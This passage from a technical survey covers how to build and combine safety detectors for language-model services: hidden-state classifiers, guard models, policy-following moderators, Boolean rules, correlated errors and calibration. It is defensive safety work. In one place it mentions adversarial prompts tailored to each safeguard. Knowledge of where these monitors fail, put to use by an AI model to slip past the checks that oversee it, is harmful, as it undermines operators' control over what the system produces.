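When the team passed these texts through the model, its internal activity often matched the intended element only weakly. The signal was clearer when they told the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, such as "making threats", and recorded its activity as it wrote. Detectors trained on this activity were more accurate than detectors trained on the plain texts or on revisions requested without naming the element.

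They also take their numbers from a different part of the model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GAVEL uses the attention outputs from layers 13 to 26 of Mistral-7B, a small open model, joined into one list per token. Across the nine misuses, detection averaged 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with feed-forward activity. More than half of that gap comes from racism, where detection rose from 31% to 100%, so an operator with other categories might gain much less. False alarms on a set of harmless conversations fell from 20.4% to 1.0%, which is a stronger reason to prefer attention outputs.

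The CAST settings above use layers 2 to 7, but Lee and colleagues searched only the first half of each model. CAST also checks the prompt once, before the model begins its answer, while GAVEL tracks what the model is doing as it writes, so the best layers for one may not suit the other.

GAVEL's classifier is a small recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next. It takes five tokens at a time and gives each element its own score between 0 and 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so one token can count as both "threaten" and "taxation".

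However, the training data contains no examples labelled with more than one element. Each sample has a "yes" for one element and a "no" for the other 22. A threat about unpaid tax in the "threaten" set would teach the network that the text is not about taxation, although the tax scam rule needs the network to detect both elements. Rozenfeld and colleagues kept the elements separate so that other people could reuse the data, and because examples of every combination would cost too much. The 23 elements have more than eight million combinations, but the nine rules depend on relatively few of them, and an operator could write examples for just those.

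As evidence that the network handles overlaps anyway, the paper reports that in 54% of conversations, several elements passed their thresholds on the same token at least once. The main text gives this as a share of detected malicious dialogues, but an appendix gives it as a share of all conversations in the evaluation set. The difference matters because the team created five harmless test conversations for every malicious one. Either way, the figure shows only that elements can fire together, because nobody checked token by token whether both detections were correct.

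### Using features that a network has already found

An operator could use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts that the model already represents, instead of choosing categories and collecting examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to convert a model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to reconstruct that activity from the list. Each position in the list is a feature, and some features respond to recognisable subjects.

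Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, turn each feature into a yes-or-no predicate:

φᵣ = 1 if feature r is above its threshold τᵣ, and 0 otherwise

We can set τᵣ to a high percentile of the feature's activity in the training data, or to its average activity plus a few standard deviations. The predicates can then go into a formula like any other verdicts.

Aswal and Hudelot's autoencoder produced 8,192 features. Most were almost never active, and discarding those left 473. Of these, 339 responded to filler, such as the word "here" in an opening phrase they had added to every prompt. The remaining 134 responded to meaningful content, such as talk of crime and evading the police. But all 134 responded strongly to several categories of harm, so none could serve as a detector for a single category, such as hate speech or crime. When Aswal and Hudelot combined all 134 into one rule with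 "or", it blocked over 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts.

This small experiment used the first layer of a model with about a billion parameters and an autoencoder trained on only 1,500 harmful prompts. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text as well, using a later layer of a larger model, might produce cleaner features. Rozenfeld and colleagues raise the more lasting objection that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and may not contain the concept that a policy needs. An operator who wants to detect legal questions might search thousands of features and find one for courtrooms and one for contracts, but none for disputes about trees.

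### Guard models with fixed categories

An operator who uses a closed model through an API can't read its hidden states, so none of these detectors will work on it directly. The operator can use a separate guard model instead, because it needs only the text.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that gives a user's request or a model's response 14 scores in a single pass, one per category of harm. It works much like the detectors above, except that the hidden states come from the guard's own language model. The team removed the last 14 of that model's 32 layers after finding that simple detectors worked better at layer 18 than at layer 32. The weights are public, and the guard runs on one data-centre graphics card.

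Ovalle and colleagues handled overlaps between categories more carefully in training than CAST does. A text that the labellers marked as fraud may also be about other illegal activities that they didn't mark. The researchers therefore gave each harmful text at most one explicit "no", for an unrelated category, and left the other unmarked categories out of the training calculation. Harmless texts counted as "no" for all 14 categories. An operator training a condition vector could do something similar by leaving crime prompts out of the negative examples for "legal".

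On the team's own benchmark, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items, the guard detected 78.6% of harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the next-best model. For harmful responses, the figures were 93.2% and 65.7%. The guard has an advantage on this benchmark because it was trained on the policy the benchmark follows. On public benchmarks, after the team removed items whose labels conflicted with that policy, the best general reasoning model scored slightly higher on average than the guard but used far more computing power.

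These rates also count a detection as correct if any of the 14 scores passes the threshold, so a request about chemical weapons counts as caught even if the guard labels it "illegal activities". That is fine for a rule that refuses all 14 categories, since it joins them with "or". A rule that contains "and" or "not" needs the right category to fire, so an operator would have to evaluate each score separately.

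*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller guard, with 0.3 billion parameters, that also covers 14 kinds of harm in one pass. The operator lists the wanted labels in the input, so choosing among the supported categories requires no retraining. Neither guard has a category for legal questions, because both teams designed theirs to find harm.

Adding a description of a new policy doesn't always help. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, an established guard model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.14 on a random sample of posts, while the general model Meta built it from had 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when it was given the full Bluesky policy, seemingly because it kept applying the definition of a violation from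 its safety training.

### Models that take a written policy

With a model trained to follow policies, adding a category means writing a definition. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made safety policies that developers can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard as prompts. The model's weights are open, and the larger version fits on a single graphics card of the type that runs Iris, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

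Detailed definitions are worth the effort. When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to the bare category names, models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. They also tried replacing the written policy with examples of past decisions in the prompt. Gemini 3.5, the best model in that comparison, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, but it took about three times as long and cost about three times as much to run with the examples. Open models took more than six times as long with the examples.

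Applying several definitions at once is much harder than applying one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which an answer counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under every policy in the prompt. The two models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, with six policies and independent errors, a model that was right 88% of the time on each would get all six right only 46% of the time. But a formula may need every verdict to be right, and an operator can't assume that a model which handles one policy well will handle six in the same prompt. Asking about each category separately may help, though six categories would then take six runs.

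These models' general sense of danger can also affect their verdicts. *LPG* reports that guards which reason freely tend to overlook details of the written policy and fall back on safety habits from training. If the policy's only question is "Is this a legal question?", such a guard might be less sure how to classify the burglary question because it mentions crime. *SingGuard* (2026) trains its guard on changing sets of rules so that it learns to pass risky content that the current policy doesn't cover. The guard's accuracy at following policies was 74%, compared with 65% for a general model, so it still made many mistakes.

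Reasoning models also tend to give extreme scores, which makes their thresholds hard to adjust. Ovalle and colleagues compared their guard, Iris, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had almost the same F1 on requests, 88.5% against 88.8%. When they raised the thresholds to limit false alarms to 5%, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, while Iris caught 78.6%. Most of DeepSeek's scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold removed many correct detections along with the false ones. A detector trained to give graded scores is better for operators who need fine adjustment.

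Some newer guards let the operator choose how much reasoning the guard does. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy and has two modes, a fast one for screening live traffic and a slower one that explains its verdict for reviewers. In both modes it can also list the categories that a text violates, which a formula needs as input.

### Choosing a detector and the breadth of a category

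The main practical differences are these:

| Detector | Works with a closed model? | To add a category | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition vector | no | collect contrasting prompts and search for settings | one check per prompt |
| GAVEL network | no | write about 300 short texts and retrain | about 0.2 ms per token |
| Sparse features | no | find suitable features, if any exist | autoencoder runs beside the model |
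| Guard with fixed categories | yes | label examples and retrain | one pass through a second model |
| Model that takes a written policy | yes | write a definition | policy and text, plus any reasoning |

A condition vector is the easiest detector to try. Lee and colleagues say most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and adding a sixth vector leaves the other five unchanged. GAVEL's network adds less than 1% to the time per token and about 150 MB of memory, but its elements share one network, so the operator should recheck the old thresholds after retraining it. For common harms such as hate speech, a ready-made guard is probably the best choice, since somebody else has already labelled the training data. For an unusual category such as "questions about law", a model that takes a written policy gives a usable detector on the first day.

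How broad a category should be depends partly on whether the rules require different actions for its parts. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, two open models, usually agreed about which posts to flag but often disagreed about the type of adult content. Qwen often labelled posts "porn" that Gemma labelled "sexual" or "figurative". If the policy is to refuse all of these, a single "adult content" category avoids the disagreement. If the policy is to allow drawings but refuse photographs, the operator has to separate them and accept the extra errors.

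The type of detector also limits how broad a category can be. A condition vector has only one direction, and there may be no single direction that fits patents, tenancies and tree roots alike. The operator could train several narrower vectors and join them with "or", though each would add false alarms. A model with a written definition can handle the broad category more easily, as long as the definition says that disputes between neighbours count.

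An operator can also use a slow detector to train a fast one. Ovalle and colleagues had a panel of language models label their 60,361 main training examples, then compared a sample of the labels with the majority view of three people. The labels matched for 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The operator of the legal assistant could write a careful definition of "legal question", have a reasoning model label a few thousand real prompts, pay lawyers to check the difficult ones, and train a faster detector on the result.

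## Calculating the errors of a combined rule

Once every category has a detector, an operator can estimate how often the whole rule will be wrong. Suppose each detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent among prompts with the same true categories. For example, among prompts that are legal and not criminal, a mistake by one detector doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Real detectors' errors are rarely independent in this way, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

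### Multiplying the rates

Each detector flags a prompt that belongs to neither A nor B with probability 0.05, so A ∧ B fires on such a prompt with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A ∨ B fires if at least one detector flags the prompt, which has probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. A ∧ ¬B fires if A's detector flags the prompt and B's does not, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The other cells can be calculated the same way.

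| Prompt belongs to | A ∧ B fires | A ∨ B fires | A ∧ ¬B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.25% | 9.75% | 4.75% |
| A only | 4.75% | 95.25% | 90.25% |
| B only | 4.75% | 95.25% | 0.25% |
| both | 90.25% | 99.75% | 4.75% |

Joining detectors with "or" quickly raises the false positive rate. If each detector has a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, five detectors flag 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of prompts that belong to no category, and ten flag 40.1%. An operator who prohibits ten kinds of content would therefore refuse two in five harmless prompts. To keep the total at 5%, each of the ten detectors would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

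With "and", the misses add up instead. A rule that requires five elements fires on only 77.4% of the prompts that contain all five. It seldom fires on prompts that contain none, but it is less reliable on prompts that contain some. The 0.25% in the table applies only to prompts in neither category. For prompts in exactly one, the rate is 4.75%, hardly better than with a single detector. For example, a tax advice service might use the rule "threaten ∧ taxation" to catch tax scams. Nearly all its prompts are about tax, so the taxation detector is almost always on, and the rule fires nearly every time the threat detector wrongly detects a threat.

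We can calculate the error rate of a longer formula by working outwards from the innermost brackets. Rozenfeld and colleagues' phishing rule is "create content ∧ (click ∨ provide something ∨ personal information)". If someone asks for a birthday poem, the bracket should be false, but at least one of its three detectors fires by mistake 14.3% of the time. The content detector correctly fires 95% of the time, so the rule wrongly flags 0.95 × 14.3% ≈ 13.5% of such requests.

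Treating the parts of a formula as independent gives the wrong error rate when the same detector appears in more than one part. If each detector has a 95% detection rate, each bracket in (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) is true for 90.25% of prompts that belong to all three categories. Treating the brackets as independent then gives a detection rate of 99.0%, which is too high because both brackets are false whenever A's detector misses. The equivalent formula A ∧ (B ∨ C) uses each detector once and gives the correct rate, 94.8%. If a formula can't be rewritten this way, the operator can list every combination of verdicts and add up the probabilities of those that make the formula true.

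Many real detectors have worse rates than 95% and 5%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that two established guard models also missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. If two detectors each missed 34.5% independently, a rule that joined them with "and" would catch only 43% of the prompts in both categories.

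### When two detectors err together

Let p and q be the chances that two detectors make an error on a prompt from a particular truth cell. Without independence, the chance that both do is

P(both err) = pq + covariance, where covariance = ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to occur together. With p = q = 0.05, the square root is 0.0475, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.0025 + 0.0238 = 0.0263. The detectors then err together on 2.6% of prompts, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

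Even without knowing the correlation, an operator can put limits on this number. The Fréchet bounds are

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both err) ≤ min(p, q)

Two errors can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, which sets the upper limit on their joint rate. If each error occurs 5% of the time, the joint rate must lie between 0 and 5%.

Each rule in the earlier table can go wrong in three ways, depending on the cell, and correlation affects them differently:

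| The rule is wrong if | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| both detectors err | 0.25% | 2.6% | 0 to 5% |
| one particular detector errs and the other is right | 4.75% | 2.4% | 0 to 5% |
| at least one detector errs | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5 to 10% |

For a prompt in neither category, A ∧ B is wrong only if both detectors err, so correlation between their errors removes much of the protection that "and" seemed to offer. A ∨ B is wrong on the same prompt if at least one detector errs. Correlation makes this less frequent, because two false alarms on one prompt cause only one wrongful refusal. On prompts in both categories, however, correlation raises the "or" rule's miss rate from 0.25% to 2.6%.

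Correlated errors also help with exemptions. Consider the rule "refuse hate speech unless a moderator wants it classified", H ∧ ¬E. The system wrongly refuses an exempt prompt if it detects the hate speech but misses the moderator's request. If the text is full of slang that makes both detectors fail, the system will often miss both and answer as it should. A correlation of 0.5 cuts these wrongful refusals from 4.75% to 2.4%. However, it raises wrongful refusals of moderators' requests about harmless text, which occur when both detectors err, from 0.25% to 2.6%.

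An operator has to check that the detectors' errors are independent within each truth cell, because the categories may be correlated. Suppose half of all prompts are in both A and B, half are in neither, and errors are independent in each cell. The two detectors' verdicts then have a correlation of 0.81 across all prompts, because both are usually right. An operator who put 0.81 into the formula would predict that A ∧ B flags 4.1% of prompts in neither category, but the true figure is 0.25%.

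A correlation measured in one cell may not apply to another. If unusual spelling lowers both detectors' scores, they are more likely to miss together when a text belongs to both categories. In the cell "A only", an error by A's detector is a miss and an error by B's is a false positive. Lower scores make the miss more likely and the false positive less likely, so the same spelling could produce a negative correlation.

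### Why detectors make the same mistakes

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams separately write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that even if the teams never communicate, their programs can fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

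To apply their model to detectors, suppose that half the prompts are easy, with an error rate of 1% for each detector, and half are hard, with an error rate of 9%. The average is 5%. On any given prompt the errors are independent, so both detectors err on 0.01² = 0.01% of easy prompts and 0.09² = 0.81% of hard ones. The average of these is 0.41%, where multiplying the overall rates would give 0.25%. In general,

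P(both err) = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across prompts

The variance is zero only if every prompt is equally hard, so Eckhardt and Lee concluded that independence requires constant difficulty. Low error rates do not guarantee independence. In one of their calculations, the average program failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicted a factor of more than 100,000.

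The correlation in the easy-and-hard example is only 0.034, yet it raises joint errors by 64%. Difficulty would have to vary far more to produce a correlation of 0.5, for example if each detector were wrong about half the time on roughly one prompt in ten and always right on the rest.

This model assumes that the same inputs are hard for every detector. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed difficulty to depend on how a team works, which replaces the variance with a covariance between two patterns of difficulty. Suppose detector A has a 1% error rate on formal prompts and 9% on slang, while B has the opposite pattern. Both then err on 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.09% of prompts, fewer than if their errors were independent across all prompts. This version suits a formula better because the formula's detectors look for different things,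 and a euphemism that hides adult content needn't make hate speech harder to recognise.

An operator can't count on negatively correlated errors, however. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the evidence and found a negative correlation in only one data set, which they called rather contrived. They also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority were still ten times as reliable as single versions on average, but some groups did worse than some single versions.

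Littlewood and colleagues add that using a different method helps little if it is much less accurate. If a detector has a 5% error rate, adding a second with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves both wrong in 2.6% of cases. Adding an independent detector with a 60% error rate instead would leave both wrong in 3% of cases.

Besides hard prompts, detectors for language models can share an underlying model and training data. Condition vectors for hate speech and adult content usually read the hidden states of the same model, so if that model represents a dialect poorly, both detectors receive poor input. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the training examples for all five of their categories, so any phrasing that GPT-4o seldom produces would be missing from all five. Buying detectors from different companies may not solve this. *Modular Safety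 Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company, with the same base architecture or of similar size made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better detectors won't automatically be more independent. The 60% can't be used in the error formula, which requires the rate at which both detectors are wrong, not how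 often they agree when they are. Two detectors that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured exactly that. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes:

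effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

Later studies found similar values. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and measured an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in family, prompt style or training seed didn't simply explain the shared errors. If correlations like those in *SynthAVE* held for two detectors with 5% error rates, both would err on 2.8% of prompts if they came from the same family and 1.9% if they didn't. Even the lower rate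 is more than seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

These studies gave every model the same task, so they probably overstate the correlation between the errors of, say, a hate speech detector and a legal question detector. The tasks were also fairly hard. Each of Kohli's models was wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and human annotators disagreed on some of the items. Error correlations among more accurate detectors could be quite different.

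*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) gives more direct evidence that some prompts are hard for every detector. It reports results for the same kind of hidden-state detector built on four language models. All four versions misclassified the same 19% of examples in the sexual content category. If their errors were independent, each detector would have to be wrong on about 66% of the examples to produce that overlap.

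In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to separate difficulty from other causes of correlated failures. They tested seven safeguards around a small language model on 100 harmful requests, with adversarial prompts tailored to each safeguard. The average correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.59, excluding a guard model that blocked nearly everything. It fell to 0.17 after they adjusted for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request, so difficulty explained most of the association. Kohli, by contrast, grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall. The measure of difficulty probably matters, since an item can be easy for people and hard for language models.

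The formulas above assume that each detector gives the same verdict in the rule as it does by itself, and a correlation coefficient doesn't show when this assumption fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the seven safeguards' separate results that the full set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83% when they ran all seven together. Some of these safeguards change the prompt or add instructions, so the later ones receive different input than when tested alone.

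*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when groups of three models failed, they tended to fail together and with high confidence. If detectors behave similarly, many of their joint errors will not be borderline cases, and small changes to the thresholds will not correct them.

### When one category shifts another's score

A detector for category A can have a different true positive rate on prompts that also belong to category B, because B can change the score the detector gives. The calculations so far have used a single rate for each detector. A detector for legal questions might catch 95% of legal questions about tenancies but only 70% of those about crime. The rule "legal ∧ crime" could then catch at most 70% of the prompts it should, however good the crime detector was.

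Research on linear probes suggests one way this can happen. A linear probe is a detector that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Sam Marks observed that probes can often read the "exclusive or" of two features from a language model's hidden states. The exclusive or of A and B, written A ⊕ B, is true when exactly one of them is true.

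This matters if the training data for A contains no examples of B. A and A ⊕ B are then true of exactly the same prompts, so training can't tell them apart, and the probe may learn a mixture. Suppose its score is 0.7 × A + 0.3 × (A ⊕ B), counting true as 1 and false as 0:

| A | B | A ⊕ B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 1.0 |
| no | no | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.3 |

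On prompts without B, any threshold between 0 and 1 makes no errors. On prompts with B, a threshold of 0.8 misses every example of A, and a threshold of 0.2 flags every prompt.

In practice, probes often handle new combinations better than this suggests. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation from a small artificial network, where reading off A ⊕ B needed much larger weights than reading off A. Training methods usually penalise large weights, so they would favour A. The shift could also arise without an exclusive-or. A commenter on Marks's post suggests that some neurons help represent both features, so B uses up part of their range and changes the representation of A.

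Lee and colleagues' training sets contain no prompts about both law and crime, so they can't be used to distinguish "legal" from "legal and not about crime". An operator who adds such prompts can check whether they helped by testing each detector on every cell in the formula.

### An experiment with 134 detectors

Aswal and Hudelot published a rare comparison of ways to combine the same set of verdicts. Each of their 134 detectors was a sparse autoencoder feature with a threshold. They tested the combinations on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

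| Rule | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least 10 firings in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |

The extreme results match the arithmetic. If 134 independent detectors each caught 95% of harmful prompts, a rule joining them with "and" would catch only 0.1%. If the rule used "or" instead, it would block 91.2% of harmless prompts even if each detector fired on only 1.8% of them.

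Counting rules lie between these extremes. They can be written with "and" and "or", but "at least 8 of 134" would take about two trillion groups of eight joined by "or". Counting also changes the meaning of the rule. It makes sense here because every feature was weak evidence of the same thing, harm in general. It doesn't suit an operator who prohibits hate speech and adult content, because either one alone should trigger the rule.

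The experiment shows the effect of the operators but is weak evidence of how well such rules could perform. It used only the first layer of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and so few test prompts that the margin of error for the best rule is about five percentage points either way. Aswal and Hudelot also searched for the best settings for each rule and do not describe using separate data to choose them, so the results may be optimistic. For comparison, a guard model of similar size blocked 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

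### Setting the thresholds together

An operator who tunes each detector separately, for instance by capping every false positive rate at 5%, can end up with a poor rule. Suppose the rule is "hate speech ∨ adult content" and the operator will accept about 5% false positives in total. The detectors have these options:

| False positive rate | Hate speech caught | Adult content caught |
|---|---|---|
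| 1% | 90% | 60% |
| 4% | 92% | 85% |

If the hate speech detector has the looser setting, the detectors catch 92% of hate speech and 60% of adult content. If the adult content detector has it, they catch 90% of hate speech and 85% of adult content. The total false positive rate is 4.96% either way, if the errors are independent, so the looser setting should go to the detector whose catch rate it raises more.

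Negating a detector reverses the effect of its threshold on refusals. If a rule refuses prompts that match A ∧ ¬B, raising A's threshold causes fewer refusals, but raising B's causes more because fewer prompts qualify for the exemption. A crime detector that triggers refusals in one rule and grants exemptions in another may therefore need a different threshold in each.

With a few detectors, the operator can try every combination of thresholds. Three detectors with ten possible thresholds each give 1,000 settings, and the software can evaluate all of them from stored scores without rerunning the detectors. For each setting, it computes how often the whole formula is wrong in each truth cell. These error rates include the effects of correlation between detectors, because all the scores come from the same real prompts. The operator discards any setting that exceeds a cell's error limit, picks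 the best of the rest and confirms the choice on new prompts. The best setting also depends on how common each cell is in the service's traffic.

*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) also derives the formula from data. The method runs all the detectors on labelled examples and counts how often each pattern of verdicts occurs among the targets, here the prompts that the system should refuse, and among the rest. It ranks the patterns by the ratio of the first frequency to the second, then adds them to the rule from the highest ratio down until the rule reaches the permitted false positive rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same verdicts catches more targets at that rate, provided the frequencies are accurate.

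If errors are independent, "and" and "or" are always among the best rules for some false positive rate. If they aren't, both can be poor choices, as one of the paper's examples shows:

| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Share of targets | Share of other prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
| yes | yes | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |
| no | no | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| no | yes | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

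Detector 2 alone is slightly better than chance, since it flags 42.5% of targets and 40% of other prompts. But with false positives capped at 10%, the best rule is "1 and not 2", which catches 37.5% of targets, compared with 32.5% for "1 and 2".

A rule chosen this way may no longer match the policy's wording, which would make it harder for an auditor to read. The number of patterns also doubles with each added detector, and many patterns will have few examples or none. Barreno and colleagues could handle 20 detectors in under a minute on the computers of the time, but they estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010), in *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space*, used an iterative search instead and found that it did significantly better than plain "and" and "or", especially when training data was limited and unbalanced. An operator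 who wants to keep a readable formula can use either method to check it. If a different formula does much better on the data, one of the detectors is probably responding to something other than its category.

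## Combining probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts

The rules so far turn each detector's score into a yes or no before combining them, which discards how far each score was from the threshold. Suppose the tax scam rule "threaten ∧ taxation" uses a threshold of 0.5 for both detectors. A message that scores 0.98 for threats and 0.97 for taxation triggers the rule, and so does a second message that scores 0.51 and 0.52. A third that scores 0.99 and 0.49 doesn't, although it looks more like a scam than the second. An operator can keep this information by combining the scores first and applying a single threshold to the result.

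### Three ways to score an "and"

The product, minimum or geometric mean of the probabilities can replace "and". For a rule with k elements, the geometric mean is the k-th root of the product.

| Scores of three elements | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.080 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

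If the scores are accurate probabilities and the elements are independent, the product is the probability that all three are present. If the elements may be dependent, the minimum score is the highest that probability can be, by the Fréchet bounds. The geometric mean isn't the probability of any particular event. It can be 43% when one element has only a 10% chance of being present, although the chance that all three are present is then at most 10%.

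Rozenfeld and colleagues use the geometric mean as a continuous score for GAVEL's rules. They say that it "drops precipitously" if any required element has a low probability, however high the others are. In the table, lowering one score from 0.9 to 0.1 divides the product and the minimum by nine but only roughly halves the geometric mean. The drop is even smaller in longer rules. With four elements at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.58, so a rule with a threshold of 0.5 would still fire without the fifth element. The geometric mean drops precipitously only when the missing element scores very close to 0.

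They also report that these scores separate harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly for nearly every rule. This doesn't support the geometric mean over the product, because taking a root preserves the order of the scores, so both methods rank conversations identically for any one "and" rule. The geometric mean is more convenient when an operator wants one threshold for rules of different lengths, since ten elements at 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9 but a product of only 0.35. The operator can compensate for the geometric mean's leniency with a higher threshold. On a three-element rule, a threshold of 0.8 for the geometric mean is equivalent to about 0.51 for the product.

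GAVEL's formula covers only "and", though six of the nine published rules also contain an "or". For categories A and B with scores a and b, the usual score for A ∨ B is either the larger of the two scores or, if the categories are independent, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The score for ¬A is 1 − a.

### Calibration

A score works as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the prompts it scores at 0.8 belong to the category. Combined detectors need calibration, but a single detector doesn't, because the operator can set its threshold wherever it works best. Suppose prompt X scores 0.7 on detector A and 0.9 on detector B, while prompt Y scores 0.9 and 0.6. The products are 0.63 and 0.54, so X seems more likely to meet the condition. But B may be overconfident. If only 60% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 belong to its category, and 50% of those it scores at 0.6,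 the corrected products are 0.42 for X and 0.45 for Y, which reverses the ranking.

To calibrate a detector, the operator runs it on labelled prompts and fits a curve that converts each score into the share of prompts with that score that belonged to the category. The curve holds only for a similar mix of prompts, because a "yes" from the same detector is right less often when the category is rarer.

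A condition vector's score is a cosine, not a probability, and its threshold can be as low as 0.02, so multiplying two of these scores means little until the operator has calibrated them. GAVEL's network was trained on examples that each contain one element. If it had learned them perfectly, its scores would add up to 1, so it would never score both "threaten" and "taxation" at 0.9. The operator would need labelled examples that contain several elements to check how accurate its scores are in those cases.

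### Weighing rules against scores

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines category probabilities with weighted rules. Its detectors give a probability for each category, such as "self-harm" or "sexual", and one for "unsafe" in general. The rules are implications, such as "self-harm → unsafe" and "self-harm instructions → self-harm". Because the rules are weighted, a combination of labels that breaks one becomes less likely but is not ruled out.

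The method considers every possible world, meaning every combination of yes and no for the categories and for "unsafe". Each world gets a value:

F = (product of the detectors' probabilities for that world) × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The probability of "unsafe" is the total value of the worlds in which it is true, divided by the total for all worlds. Suppose a category has probability 0.9, "unsafe" has 0.4, and the rule "category → unsafe" has weight 2. The rule multiplies the value of each world that satisfies it by e², or about 7.39.

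| Category | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Satisfies the rule? | Value F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | yes | 2.66 |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | no | 0.54 |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes | 0.30 |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes | 0.44 |

The two "unsafe" worlds total 2.96 and all four total 3.94, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The rule also lowers the category's probability from 0.90 to 0.81, because doubt about "unsafe" is evidence against the category. Increasing the weight can't raise the probability of "unsafe" above 0.87, its value when the rule allows no exceptions.

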